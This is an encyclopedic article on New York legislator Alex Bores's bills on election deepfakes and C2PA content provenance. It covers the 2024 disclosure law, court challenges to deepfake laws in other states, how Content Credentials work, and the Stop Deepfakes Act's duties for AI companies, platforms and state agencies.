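# Alex Bores's deepfake and content provenance legislation in New York

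## New York's 2024 election deepfake law and the bill behind it

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. He has a computer science degree and calls himself the first Democrat with one to win a seat in Albany, the state capital, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker wants to watermark authentic content*. He also wrote the RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign an amended version, Newsday reported. His work on deepfakes began in 2023, when he introduced a bill to label AI-made campaign material. The election deepfake law that the state enacted in 2024 shares some of that bill's wording. He then turned to content provenance, the record of where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. His provenance bills build on a technical standard called C2PA, and the main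 one, the Stop Deepfakes Act, passed both houses of the legislature in June 2026.

A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, that shows something that did not happen. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes as early as 2019, and more states followed in 2023, once generative AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for such laws, lists Washington and Minnesota as enacting theirs in May of that year and Michigan in November. The group worries most about a fake video appearing hours before an election, when nobody has time to debunk it. Bores's own reason, given in WENY's *New law seeks to clarify AI regulations for political communications* (2024), was that New Yorkers are used to fake emails and texts, but "inherently we trust things we see with our own eyes".

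### The PAID Act

Bores introduced the Political Artificial Intelligence Disclaimer (PAID) Act on 10 May 2023, with Latrice Walker as co-sponsor. Section 14-106 of the state's Election Law already required political committees to put the words "Paid for by" and their name on the communications they bought. The bill, whose successive versions appear in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A7106B* (2023), would have added a second label under the same section. Any covered political communication that contained synthetic media, from a flyer to an automated phone call, would have had to state "This political communication was created with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The sentence would have had to be legible in print and digital material, and clearly spoken on radio and in phone calls.

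The definition of synthetic media covered any text, image, video or sound that AI algorithms had created or modified, even in part, and did not mention deception. A leaflet drafted with a chatbot's help would have needed the same label as a forged confession. The rule was simple because a campaign only had to know which tools it had used. But voters could not have used the label to tell whether the content was false, and as AI tools spread through ordinary office software, nearly everything would have needed it.

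Bores amended the bill twice. The version of 31 May 2023 dropped a section that would have changed the state's Legislative Law and set a starting date of 1 January 2024. The version of 18 March 2024 added another subdivision, and the official summary mentions a requirement that committees keep records of their use of synthetic media. The number of sponsors grew from two to 23, but the bill never left the Assembly's election law committee, and Public Citizen lists it as failed in June 2024. By then, different legislation on the same subject had become law.

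### What the 2024 law requires

The legislature enacted the election deepfake law through the state budget in April 2024. The law is subpart B of part MM of chapter 58 of the laws of 2024, as cited in the New York State Assembly's *A. 10260* (2024), a bill Bores introduced in May 2024 to amend it. Pluribus News credits Bores with having "led the passage" of the law. Budget bills don't name individual members as sponsors, so the bill can't be used to check that claim, and the best evidence of his influence is in the law's wording.

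The law regulates "materially deceptive media". In the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, the term covers any image, video, audio, text or other technological representation of speech or conduct, wholly or partly created or modified, that meets three conditions at once:

- it has a convincing appearance, "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person";
- it depicts a scenario that did not occur, or significantly alters one that did;
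- someone made it with software, machine learning, AI or any other technological means.

The last condition excludes very little. The law covers a forger who splices a video by hand in an editing program as well as one who uses an AI generator.

Any person, company, campaign or organisation that distributes or publishes a political communication containing such media must disclose the manipulation if they have actual knowledge that the media is materially deceptive. The required words are "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". On visual media, they must be easy to read and no smaller than the other text. In audio, a speaker must say them at the beginning, at the end and at least every two minutes in between.

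The law exempts satire and parody. It also exempts news organisations that report on a fake and make clear that its authenticity is in doubt, and platforms, websites and newspapers that carry material supplied by others. A broadcaster paid to air an advert is not liable if it has disclaimer rules consistent with the law and gave them to the buyer.

Only a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the materially deceptive media may sue under the law. The candidate can win a court order against distribution, plus court costs and attorneys' fees, but not damages. The provision itself sets no fine or criminal penalty. The case goes to the front of the court's calendar. The candidate must prove the use of such media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

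Some of these provisions date from an amendment two months later. The April text also bound anyone who "should know" that the material was deceptive, and broadcasters feared being drawn into candidates' disputes. Bores's bill A. 10260 would have confined the duty to whoever created the media, required actual knowledge, and exempted broadcasters almost entirely. The legislature instead passed a separate bill, S9678, from Senator Kristen Gonzalez. It adopted the actual-knowledge standard and protected broadcasters that pass on the disclaimer rules, but it kept the duty on distributors and publishers. LegiScan's *NY S09678* (2024) records an Assembly vote of 141 to 0 and Hochul's signature on 28 June. The clause on lawsuits still refers to people who "knew or should have known", although the duty to label now arises only with actual knowledge.

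Judging by the wording, the law takes its framework from the PAID Act: the place in section 14-106, the phrase "produced by or includes", the inclusion of text and of partly modified media, and the rule that a spoken statement satisfies the disclosure duty in audio. The test of realism matches a 2023 bill by Assembly member Clyde Vanel almost word for word. The term "materially deceptive media", the label, the candidate's right to sue, the fast court procedure and the standard of proof all match a bill that Gonzalez introduced in February 2024. The enacted law dropped the PAID Act's central idea, a label on everything made or altered with AI, and instead covers media that would fool a reasonable person.

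Suppose that a week before an election, a political committee airs a radio advert in which a clone of the opposing candidate's voice promises to close the local hospital. The recording meets the law's definition because it sounds convincing, depicts speech that did not occur, and was made with software. The committee knows the voice is fake because it commissioned the clone. It may still run the advert if a speaker says "This audio has been manipulated" at the start and again at the end. Without that disclaimer, the candidate can apply to the state supreme court, which in New York is a trial court. The judge must grant preliminary relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win and a remedy is still possible before the vote. The station is not liable if it gave the committee its disclaimer rules, and a supporter who shares the clip believing it to be real has no obligation under the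 law.

### Bans, and the free-speech objection

Other New York legislators wanted to go further. Vanel's *Assembly Bill A6790A* (2023) would have made it a felony to create a realistic fake and cause its release within 60 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or unduly influence the result. Labeling the fake would not have been a defense. Vanel reintroduced the bill in March 2025 as A6491.

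Gonzalez's S8631, the New York State Senate's *New York false AI representations act* (2024), would in practice have been a disclosure rule with heavier penalties than the one New York adopted, though it looks like a ban at first. It would have let candidates sue for compensatory and punitive damages over deceptive media, but the "has been manipulated" label would have been a complete defence.

A third bill, A235, would have required owners and operators of generative AI systems to offer public officials and candidates a way to opt out of depiction and, within 60 days of a request, to prevent users from making deepfakes of them, according to the Reason Foundation's *New York's proposed political deepfake ban suppresses speech*. Public Citizen lists S8631 as having failed in June 2024 and the other two bills in June 2026.

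The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that giving politicians a veto over how they are depicted would suppress parody and other protected political speech. It argues that libel and slander law already give injured candidates a remedy, and that a state cannot stop people elsewhere from posting. Defenders answer that a libel verdict comes long after the election, and that requiring a label is different from banning content. State senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* that the law "just requires disclosure" and does not stop anyone from publishing.

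Federal judges in three states have sided largely with the objectors. The fullest reasoning comes from California, where the statute AB 2839 barred materially deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate and let any recipient sue. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing robocalls in a fake Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in 2024. But because the law singled out speech by its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available. Mendez ruled that it failed, pointing to fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law as alternatives, and suggested that a narrower statute might let only candidates who had suffered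 actual harm sue. He also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke" in satire, which California required to be labeled in type so large that it could fill the screen.

Mendez also struck down a companion statute, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove reported deepfakes. A lawyer for one of the plaintiffs told the Southern California Record, in remarks published by Legal Newsline, that the ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The ruling has little bearing on New York, whose law exempts platforms and expressly preserves Section 230's protections.

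Hawaii's law came closer to a disclosure rule, since it allowed otherwise prohibited material that carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park still struck it down in January 2026. She relied on the same alternatives as Mendez and found the ban on "reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's prospects too vague to enforce fairly, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Calvert (2026) writes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that one plaintiff planned to post an AI image of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor. New York's satire exception would probably cover that image without a label.

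The closest case is in Montana, where the law requires a disclaimer, within 60 days of an election, on AI-generated depictions meant to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and his political action committee had sent mailers with AI images of candidates holding pride flags to criticise their voting records. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law likely violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). She barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, but not against anyone else.

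The reasoning in these cases extends to disclosure rules, but none of the orders applies to New York's. The rulings come from trial courts in another federal circuit and do not bind New York judges. New York's law also avoids several of the faults the judges found. It does not require labels on satire, it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, it lets only the depicted candidate sue, and it imposes no damages or prison terms. Because the law sits next to the "Paid for by" rule, the state can argue for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign-finance disclosure. Mendez rejected that argument for California, however, and held that strict scrutiny applies even to a bare transparency rule if it compels non-commercial speech. If a New York court agreed with him, the state would have to show why fact-checking and defamation suits are not enough, which California and Hawaii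 both failed to do. The question also affects other states, since about 31 regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 of those require disclosure, according to Walker (2026) in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

### Hochul's proposal and the law in use

In January 2026, a few weeks before the Hawaii ruling, Governor Hochul proposed adding a ban to New York's labeling requirement. It would bar campaigns from spreading AI-generated images of people, including opponents, without their consent in the 90 days before an election. The plan also covered false information about when and where to vote and who can vote, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reported that Hochul put her measure on political deepfakes in her budget bill, alongside one on provenance labels for AI content.

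During the 2025 race for mayor of New York City, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted an AI video that showed Zohran Mamdani eating rice with his hands while Mamdani's supporters shoplifted and sold drugs. The campaign then took it down and called it an error. In WSHU's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026), the governor's office said the target was "malicious deep fakes that impersonate real people". A ban on depicting people without their consent would still have been harder to defend in court than the existing label requirement, for the reasons Mendez and Park gave.

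The ban did not become law. The legislature finished the budget in late May, 57 days late. On 10 August, Hughes (2026) wrote in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* that New York still had no law against AI in campaign adverts, only the disclosure rule. Public Citizen lists no New York election deepfake bill from the 2025–26 session as passed.

That left the 2024 law to deal with the governor's re-election race. In May 2026 her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* in which cloned voices of Hochul and Mamdani, by then mayor, defended higher utility bills. City & State asked his campaign about the missing disclaimer (*Hochul said what???*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that satire needs none, but the campaign added a "Made with AI" tag to the post, though not to the video. The case is hard because nobody would mistake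 the drawings for reality, but the voices sounded real and the law's definition includes the words "visually or audibly". The election lawyer Sarah Steiner told the magazine that an average viewer could take the audio for genuine, and that calling something parody does not make it so. The magazine described the law as untested.

Blakeman carried on, and Newsday counted at least 17 videos with apparent AI content between 1 January and 17 July, some without a disclosure. Blakeman defended the adverts as humour, while a Hochul campaign spokesman told ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026) that they were "straight up lying". On 10 August Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic chair, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections, alleging that Blakeman was breaking the disclosure law and using public matching funds to do so. The board declined to comment. Only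 the candidate depicted can use the law's fast procedure, so it was open to Hochul but not to Jacobs. There is no report that she sued, and no court order or penalty under the 2024 law is known as of early December 2026.

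## How C2PA works and the bills Bores planned around it

New York's 2024 law depends on somebody knowing that a piece of media is fake. Detection software can help, but it has to keep catching up as generators improve. Bores called this a "cat and mouse game" when he described his plans for the 2025 session to Pluribus News. "It is easier to prove what is real than to detect what is fake," he said. Under his approach, viewers would check a record that the camera or software attached when it made the picture, instead of having to search the picture for signs of forgery.

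The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity had already published an open standard for such a record, known by the coalition's initials, C2PA. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it. Bores thought a state could help bring the standard into general use, and he hoped New York would become a national model, according to NewDEAL Leaders' *New York Assembly Member Alex Bores Announced Legislative Effort for Digital Labelling*.

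### What the camera records and signs

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) gives the example of a photograph taken with a camera or phone that supports the standard. The device first writes statements about the file, called assertions. These can include details of the camera, its GPS location and a thumbnail of the image. One assertion holds a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the image data. With SHA2-256, one of the formulas C2PA uses, the code is always 256 bits long, however large the picture, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second picture with the same code.

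The camera then creates a "claim", which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the claim has not changed since. Software can use the hashes in the claim to detect changes to the assertions, and the hash among the assertions to detect changes to the picture.

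The assertions, claim and signature together form a Content Credential. The camera embeds it in the image file as metadata, or information about the image. An AI generator follows the same steps, but its record includes a field that identifies the image as AI output. An editing program adds a new signed record of its changes and keeps the earlier records.

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a signature is of little use unless the viewer knows whose it is. A certificate links the public key to a named signer, such as a camera manufacturer, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates. Web browsers use similar lists to check that websites are genuine. The resemblance is deliberate, because the coalition preferred established technology to new inventions (C2PA, 2025). A trusted time-stamp lets software confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the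 file was signed.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in Queens with a C2PA camera, crops out a parked car in an editing program that also supports the standard, and posts the result on a platform that keeps the record.

When the program opens the file, it checks the camera's record against the full picture and notes the result. After the crop, it hashes the smaller picture, lists the crop as an action, and signs a second record that includes the first. A viewer whose app supports C2PA sees an icon on the post and can open it to read about the camera and the crop. The app can confirm that the cropped picture matches the second record, but it can't repeat the hash check for the camera's record because the file no longer contains the pixels outside the crop. For that check, the viewer relies on the program's note, as C2PA acknowledges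 in an explainer for general readers.

Suppose someone downloads the picture and changes one pixel, using software that ignores C2PA but leaves the record in the file. The hash no longer matches, so the viewer's app can report that the picture has changed since it was signed. The hash doesn't show how much it changed. Adding a shark to the floodwater would cause the same mismatch as changing the pixel. So would a platform's routine recompression, unless the platform signs a new record of what it did.

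A forger could also reopen the shark picture in a C2PA program and export it with a new, valid signature. The explainer describes an innocent version of this, in which someone crops a picture in an unsupported tool, and says the new signer "implicitly attests" to the unrecorded crop. The program should also note that the older record failed its check, but that note is in the file's history, where a viewer who looks only for the icon could miss it.

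Deleting the metadata is even easier. The viewer then sees a picture with no icon, as they would if it came from an old phone or an AI generator that never wrote a record. C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, because the standard is optional. A missing record only becomes suspicious once nearly all other images have one, which is probably why Bores told Pluribus News that 90 to 95 per cent of images would need the standard for it to succeed.

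When a record is stripped from a picture, a copy can sometimes be found in an online database. *Durable Content Credentials*, guidance from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes C2PA, describes two ways to find it. One is a watermark, an invisible signal that software hides in the picture and that can survive the loss of the metadata. The other is a content fingerprint, which a search service computes from the picture's features. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can still match after someone resizes or recompresses the picture, but for the same reason it can match a near duplicate. A watermark can point to one particular record, but someone must have added it beforehand. The initiative recommends using both.

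Either method fails if nobody stored a copy of the record. A successful search recovers only the history of the original file. If the platform recompressed the picture, the hash still will not match, so the viewer has to compare the copy with the original or its thumbnail to judge whether anyone tampered with the copy.

### What a valid signature proves

When every check succeeds, the viewer knows that the picture and its record have not changed since signing, and that the signer held a certificate from an authority on the trust list. But C2PA says that provenance information "alone cannot tell you" whether content is true, accurate or factual. A staged photograph gets a valid record, and a genuine one keeps its valid record when someone reposts it with a false caption.

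A camera that signs its photos will also sign an authentic photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. Developers raised this problem when Apple introduced Reference Image, an iPhone camera mode that signs pictures at the sensor, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses it by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers still images but not video, the format of many political deepfakes.

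The signature also provides little information about the photographer. The core standard does not cover the identity of the people behind a picture, although extensions can add it, and the signer may be the company whose camera or software made the record. C2PA attributes to the signer only the assertions in the record that the signer created, not those that the software gathered from elsewhere.

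All of this assumes that the standard is secure in practice. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarizes a technical study of the specifications, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### Four bills and a possible fifth

Bores told Pluribus News that he would introduce four C2PA bills in 2025 and was considering a fifth for later. Each would have secured a different step between when a picture is made and when someone sees it.

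| Proposal | Link in the chain | Outcome in the 2025–26 session |
|---|---|---|
| AI image generators tag their output | Creation of synthetic images | Part of A6540, the Stop Deepfakes Act |
| Government agencies use C2PA on media they create | Creation and publication of official media | Part of A6540 |
| Social media companies preserve C2PA metadata on uploads | Distribution | Part of A6540 |
| Political campaigns apply C2PA, starting with statewide races in 2027 | Publication of campaign media | Separate bill, A8523; no floor vote |
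| Cameras and smartphones sold in New York have C2PA built in | Creation of ordinary photographs and video | Not introduced |

The other proposals depended heavily on the platform rule. If a platform stripped the metadata from the flood photograph, viewers would gain nothing from the information that the camera and the editing program had recorded. A rule against deleting metadata is not quite enough, though, because the picture will fail the check if a platform keeps the record but recompresses the image.

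Bores's stated aim was to prove what is real, but without the hardware rule, no bill in the first group would have required a provenance record on an ordinary photograph of a real event. The strongest duties at the point of creation fell on AI generators, so the bills would have done more to mark synthetic images than to authenticate real ones. A phone picture of the Queens flood would have carried a record only if the phone's manufacturer had chosen to support the standard.

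The four bills Bores planned became two. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* page for Bores lists only A6540 and A8523 on provenance, with no separate bill for platforms or agencies. Bores introduced A6540 on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the matching Senate bill, S6954, on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *Stop Deepfakes Act* (2025) already combined the duties of AI companies, social media platforms and state agencies in one text. The Assembly replaced A6540 with the Senate version on 4 June 2026, according to *A 6540* on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and the bill still contained all three duties.

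The campaign rule is probably in a separate bill because it belongs in the Election Law, while the Stop Deepfakes Act amends the General Business Law. The two bills' drafting numbers, 07928 and 07930, are almost consecutive, which suggests that work on both began at about the same time. But Bores introduced the campaign bill on 20 May, eleven weeks after the other.

### The campaign bill

The New York State Assembly's *Election Content Accountability Act* (2025), A8523, would require campaigns for governor, lieutenant governor, attorney general and comptroller to attach a C2PA record to every political communication that includes images or video. The record would have to disclose the type of device or service used, any use of AI, which portions are synthetic, the name of the AI provider, and the time and date. It could not include personal information or data that might identify a particular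 user's device.

The bill would amend the same section of the Election Law as the 2024 disclaimer requirement. Unlike that requirement, it would require a provenance record for genuine pictures as well as fakes, with no exemption for satire, so a video like Blakeman's cartoon of Hochul and Mamdani would need one. Voters would see the record only if the platform preserved it and they used an app that displays it. A court that shared Judge Mendez's view of compelled political speech might still object to requiring it.

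The drafting leaves some odd gaps. The bill's title refers to "all audio, images or videos", but it requires a record only for communications with images or video. A radio advert or robocall with a cloned voice would not need one. The text makes no exception for print, so it appears to require a record for a leaflet with a photograph, even though paper can't hold metadata. The rule binds only a candidate's campaign, so it doesn't cover political action committees.

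Enforcement would also be awkward, because the attorney general's office is one of the four offices that the bill covers. An attorney general seeking re-election would be policing both their own campaign and their opponent's. They could impose penalties of up to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation and up to $50,000 for any other, and could write the rules on acceptable formats and methods.

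Bores had spoken of starting in 2027, but the bill's requirements start with "the two thousand thirty election cycle". The delay may be smaller than it looks, because the bill does not define when that cycle begins, and New York elects all four officers together every four years, which makes 2030 the first regular contest after 2026. The main requirements would expire on 31 December 2030, after a single statewide election.

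The Assembly bill never left committee. FastDemocracy's *A 8523* shows that it was referred to the election law committee in May 2025 and again in January 2026, with no action since. The Senate elections committee, which Senator Gonzalez chairs, approved her version, S7963, on 26 February 2026. Her office described it in the New York State Senate's *Elections Cybersecurity and Content Provenance Requirement Passes Elections Committee, among 11 Bills* (2026) as a requirement for "all political communications", far broader than the four campaigns in the Assembly text. The bill reached third reading, the last stage before a floor vote, on 5 March. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June without voting on it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 7963*. Unless the legislature acts before its two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, sponsors will have to introduce the proposal again.

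### Cameras and phones without a mandate

Bores introduced no hardware bill in 2025 or 2026, but manufacturers have begun to supply that link themselves. Sony's cameras can sign still photographs in the C2PA format, and in September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed the feature as something he and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS had sought for more than a decade. They began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They spoke to Apple in about 2016.

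In Apple's version, the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, then Apple's cloud servers develop the picture and issue it under Apple's signature. InfoQ describes this as moving trust away from C2PA, since the viewer relies on Apple instead of the coalition's list of certificate authorities. Bores's fifth bill would have required C2PA in every phone sold in New York, so Apple might have had to support it alongside its own system.

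## The Stop Deepfakes Act from introduction to the governor's desk

The Stop Deepfakes Act combines the measures Bores had planned for AI companies, online platforms and state agencies. The final text, Senate bill S6954-B, is identical to the last Assembly version, A6540-E.

The duties of all three depend on the bill's definition of provenance data, which must take the form of a Content Credential or "another substantially similar method". The record can follow C2PA's specification or one from another established standards body, if that standard adopts generally accepted security practices, so a company's private format would not qualify. The record must cover the content's origin, later edits and any use of generative AI. Whenever the medium permits, it must also be signed and cryptographically bound to the file, as a C2PA record is.

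The definition excludes personal information and any device or service data that someone could reasonably link to a particular user, such as an internet address. Users can choose to include such details, so a photojournalist could add their name. But the record on a deepfake would normally identify the company whose system made it, not the person who asked for it.

### What AI companies must attach

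If a company releases a new image generator after the law takes effect and a user asks it for a picture of the state Capitol in Albany on fire, the company must attach a record to the picture. The record must identify the picture as synthetic and give the company's name, the type of system used, and the time and date when the company applied the record. Where technically feasible, it must also mark which portions the system generated, which here means the whole picture.

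The duty covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to both free and paid systems, and to both individuals and companies, with no minimum number of users.

If the user had uploaded a real photograph of the Capitol and asked the generator only to brighten it, the picture would not need a record. The bill exempts systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. Adding flames would clearly require a record. Removing a bystander is harder to classify because it is a routine edit that can change what a picture shows. The exemption closely follows Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It also uses that law's word "deployer", which the New York bill does not define.

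Under the bill, websites that host other people's generators could not offer one if they knew its provider did not attach the required records, and they could not deliberately stop a provider from attaching them. The bill doesn't require a site to check for the records, so a site that never tests its generators might be at less legal risk than one that does. Cloud computing services are exempt when they make a system available solely at a customer's direction.

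The bill is least clear about openly released models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Their developers count as providers, and the bill has no exemption for them. A hobbyist who substantially modifies an open model and publishes the result would also become a provider. But a developer can't attach a record to a picture made on somebody else's machine. It could build a signing step into the software, but a user could remove it. The software would also need access to a private key, and if that key came with the download, anyone could extract it and sign false records. The bill does not say whether a developer has complied if users can turn the signing off.

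These rules don't cover existing systems unless someone modifies them after the law takes effect. The bill doesn't define "modified", but companies update commercial generators so often that most would probably be covered before long. An open model that people have already downloaded could keep producing unmarked pictures indefinitely.

### What platforms must keep and show

When the user posts the picture of the burning Capitol on a social network, the platform may not delete the record, separate it from the picture or degrade it while the picture stays up, unless the law requires it to. The platform must also show the record's contents in a form a reasonable person would notice and understand. Other users could see that AI made the picture, which company's system made it and when the company attached the record. The display must also give the type of device or service, the tool that attached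 the record and the portions AI generated, as far as reliable information is available.

Ordinary recompression can leave a picture's provenance record in place but make it fail the hash check, and it is unclear whether this would break the rule against degrading provenance data. The bill does not explicitly require a platform to sign a new record after recompressing a picture.

The display must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or modify". A platform can't prevent someone from taking a screenshot and cropping out the label. If that person uploads the screenshot, the new file has no record for the platform to keep or show. The bill does not require platforms to look for unmarked AI images, and it does not forbid users from stripping records from files.

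The rules apply to any "large online platform", a term that covers social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines that distribute content to people who did not help create it. Messaging services count if they let users send content to more than 100 people at once. The definition has no other size threshold, so a small local forum could qualify if it met New York's existing definition of social media. Storage and messaging services designed mainly for closed groups, such as workplaces, must preserve provenance data but don't have to display it.

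### State agencies and enforcement

Suppose the state's Office of General Services, which runs the Capitol, then posts the picture on its website to tell people that the fire is not real. The office must ensure "to the extent practicable" that the image carries provenance data. It could keep the AI company's record if it downloaded the original file, but it would have to attach its own if it had only a screenshot.

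The agency rule covers all audio, images and video that an agency publishes electronically, including genuine photographs. It is the only part of the bill that requires anyone to attach a record to real media, which makes it the closest to Bores's stated aim of proving what is real. The text does not define "practicable", so an agency might argue that compliance is not practicable because it has no suitable cameras or no money for new software.

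The attorney general would enforce the act. After giving at least five days' notice, the office could ask a court for an injunction without proving that anyone was harmed. The court could also impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, intentional or not. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each unmarked picture counted separately, the owner of a generator that produced 1,000 of them could owe $25 million. If all of them together counted as one violation, a large company could easily afford the penalty. State agencies aren't exempt from these remedies, although the attorney general normally represents them in court.

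### From the first version to the last

Bores and Senator Gounardes introduced their bills in March 2025. The title of the original Senate version already provided for the law to expire. The Assembly bill then went through five amended versions. The table compares the first of these, A6540-A, as published by the New York State Senate, with the text that passed.

| Provision | A6540-A, 2 May 2025 | A6540-E, 27 May 2026 |
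|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard | C2PA only | C2PA or another established body's standard |
| Standard editing | No exemption | Exempt |
| Platforms covered | Social media | Social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search |
| Platforms' duty | Preserve provenance data | Preserve and display it |
| Personal information | Excluded | Excluded unless the user chooses to include it |
| Attorney general's rules | Could require additional data | No such power |
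| Expiry | 31 December 2030 | None |

The expiry date was removed within a month. The version of 30 May 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, allowed standards that other bodies might publish after the law took effect. It excluded tools that could only change existing material, giving red-eye filters as the example.

The Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *S 6954*. Five days later the Assembly substituted the Senate version for its own and placed it on the calendar, but FastDemocracy lists no Assembly vote in 2025. BillTrack50's *NY S06954* shows the bill back in a Senate committee on 7 January 2026, and the Senate had to pass it again.

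By 12 January, the Assembly text no longer let the attorney general require additional data, as the version published by the New York State Senate shows. It still required platforms only to preserve provenance data, and that rule still covered only social media. The amendment of 27 May extended the rule to the other kinds of platform and required platforms to display the data. It also eased the requirements on AI companies by widening the editing exemption, accepting existing alternatives to C2PA, and requiring them to mark the AI-generated portions only where feasible.

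The Senate passed the final text on 4 June 2026. The *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) by O'Donnell Solutions, a lobbying firm, lists the votes as 60 to 1 in the Senate and 141 to 0 in the Assembly.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes argued that people who wondered whether an image was real could now "ask the image itself". His office's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (2026) called the bill "light-touch" because images, video and audio already routinely carry metadata. It named fraud, disinformation and non-consensual pornography among the dangers, and said provenance data would help artists show whether a person or a machine had made a work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Gounardes also said the bill would require metadata on "all AI content", but this overstates its reach, since it leaves out text and unmodified older systems.

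O'Donnell Solutions names C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, as an advocate of the Stop Deepfakes Act. Its summary mentions industry concerns about the legislature's ban on personalized pricing but no opponents of the act. No company or trade group is publicly known to have opposed the final version. That doesn't rule out private lobbying, especially since the duty to display provenance data was added only about a week before the Senate vote.

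### The California model

O'Donnell Solutions says the bill is based on a similar California law but doesn't name it. The closest match is California's AI Transparency Act, enacted as SB 942 in 2024 and expanded through AB 853 in 2025. Its list of large online platforms is almost the same as New York's, but it covers only those with more than two million unique monthly users. New York's drafters appear to have borrowed the definition without this minimum. California's rules for AI companies also apply only to generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users.

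They also seem to have moved a requirement from AI companies to platforms. California requires AI companies to offer users a visible label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. New York applies nearly the same words to the platforms' display, without the allowance for feasibility.

California's law is broader in other respects. It requires the covered AI companies to provide a free tool for checking whether their systems made a piece of content. It also requires makers of cameras and phones to give users the option of a provenance record on devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. This requirement resembles the hardware bill that Bores never introduced. New York adds the duty on state agencies and sets a higher maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation. California's maximum is $5,000, but it counts each day as a separate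 violation.

California's AB 853 set its platform duties to begin in January 2027. A platform large enough to fall under both laws could use much of its California system in New York, but a smaller one would have to build or buy a system for New York alone.

### The bill on training data

Bores and Gounardes also won passage of the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, A6578, which would require developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data whenever they release or substantially modify a model. According to *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, developers would have to disclose the data's sources, whether it included copyrighted or personal information, whether they had bought or licensed it, and how they processed it. MultiState says the disclosures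 would be more detailed than those under a similar California law from 2024. The Assembly passed the bill 137 to 1 and the Senate 53 to 7, and there is no report that Hochul has signed or vetoed it.

### Hochul's decision

Hochul had proposed similar requirements in the budget she released on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Law reported that her plan would have required providers of AI-generated content to tag it with identifying data, and major platforms such as Meta and X to keep the tags. There is no report that the tagging rule became law. The legislature passed the Stop Deepfakes Act about a week after it finished the budget, and it would have had little reason to do so if the budget had already imposed the same duties. The proposal is still good evidence that Hochul accepts the basic idea.

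Hochul's veto of another AI bill in November is a reason for caution. That bill, from Assembly member Vanel and Senator Gonzalez, would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be inaccurate, and it had also passed almost unanimously. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and wrote that it might violate free-speech protections by covering artistic or expressive content not meant to be factual, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied the governor on it.

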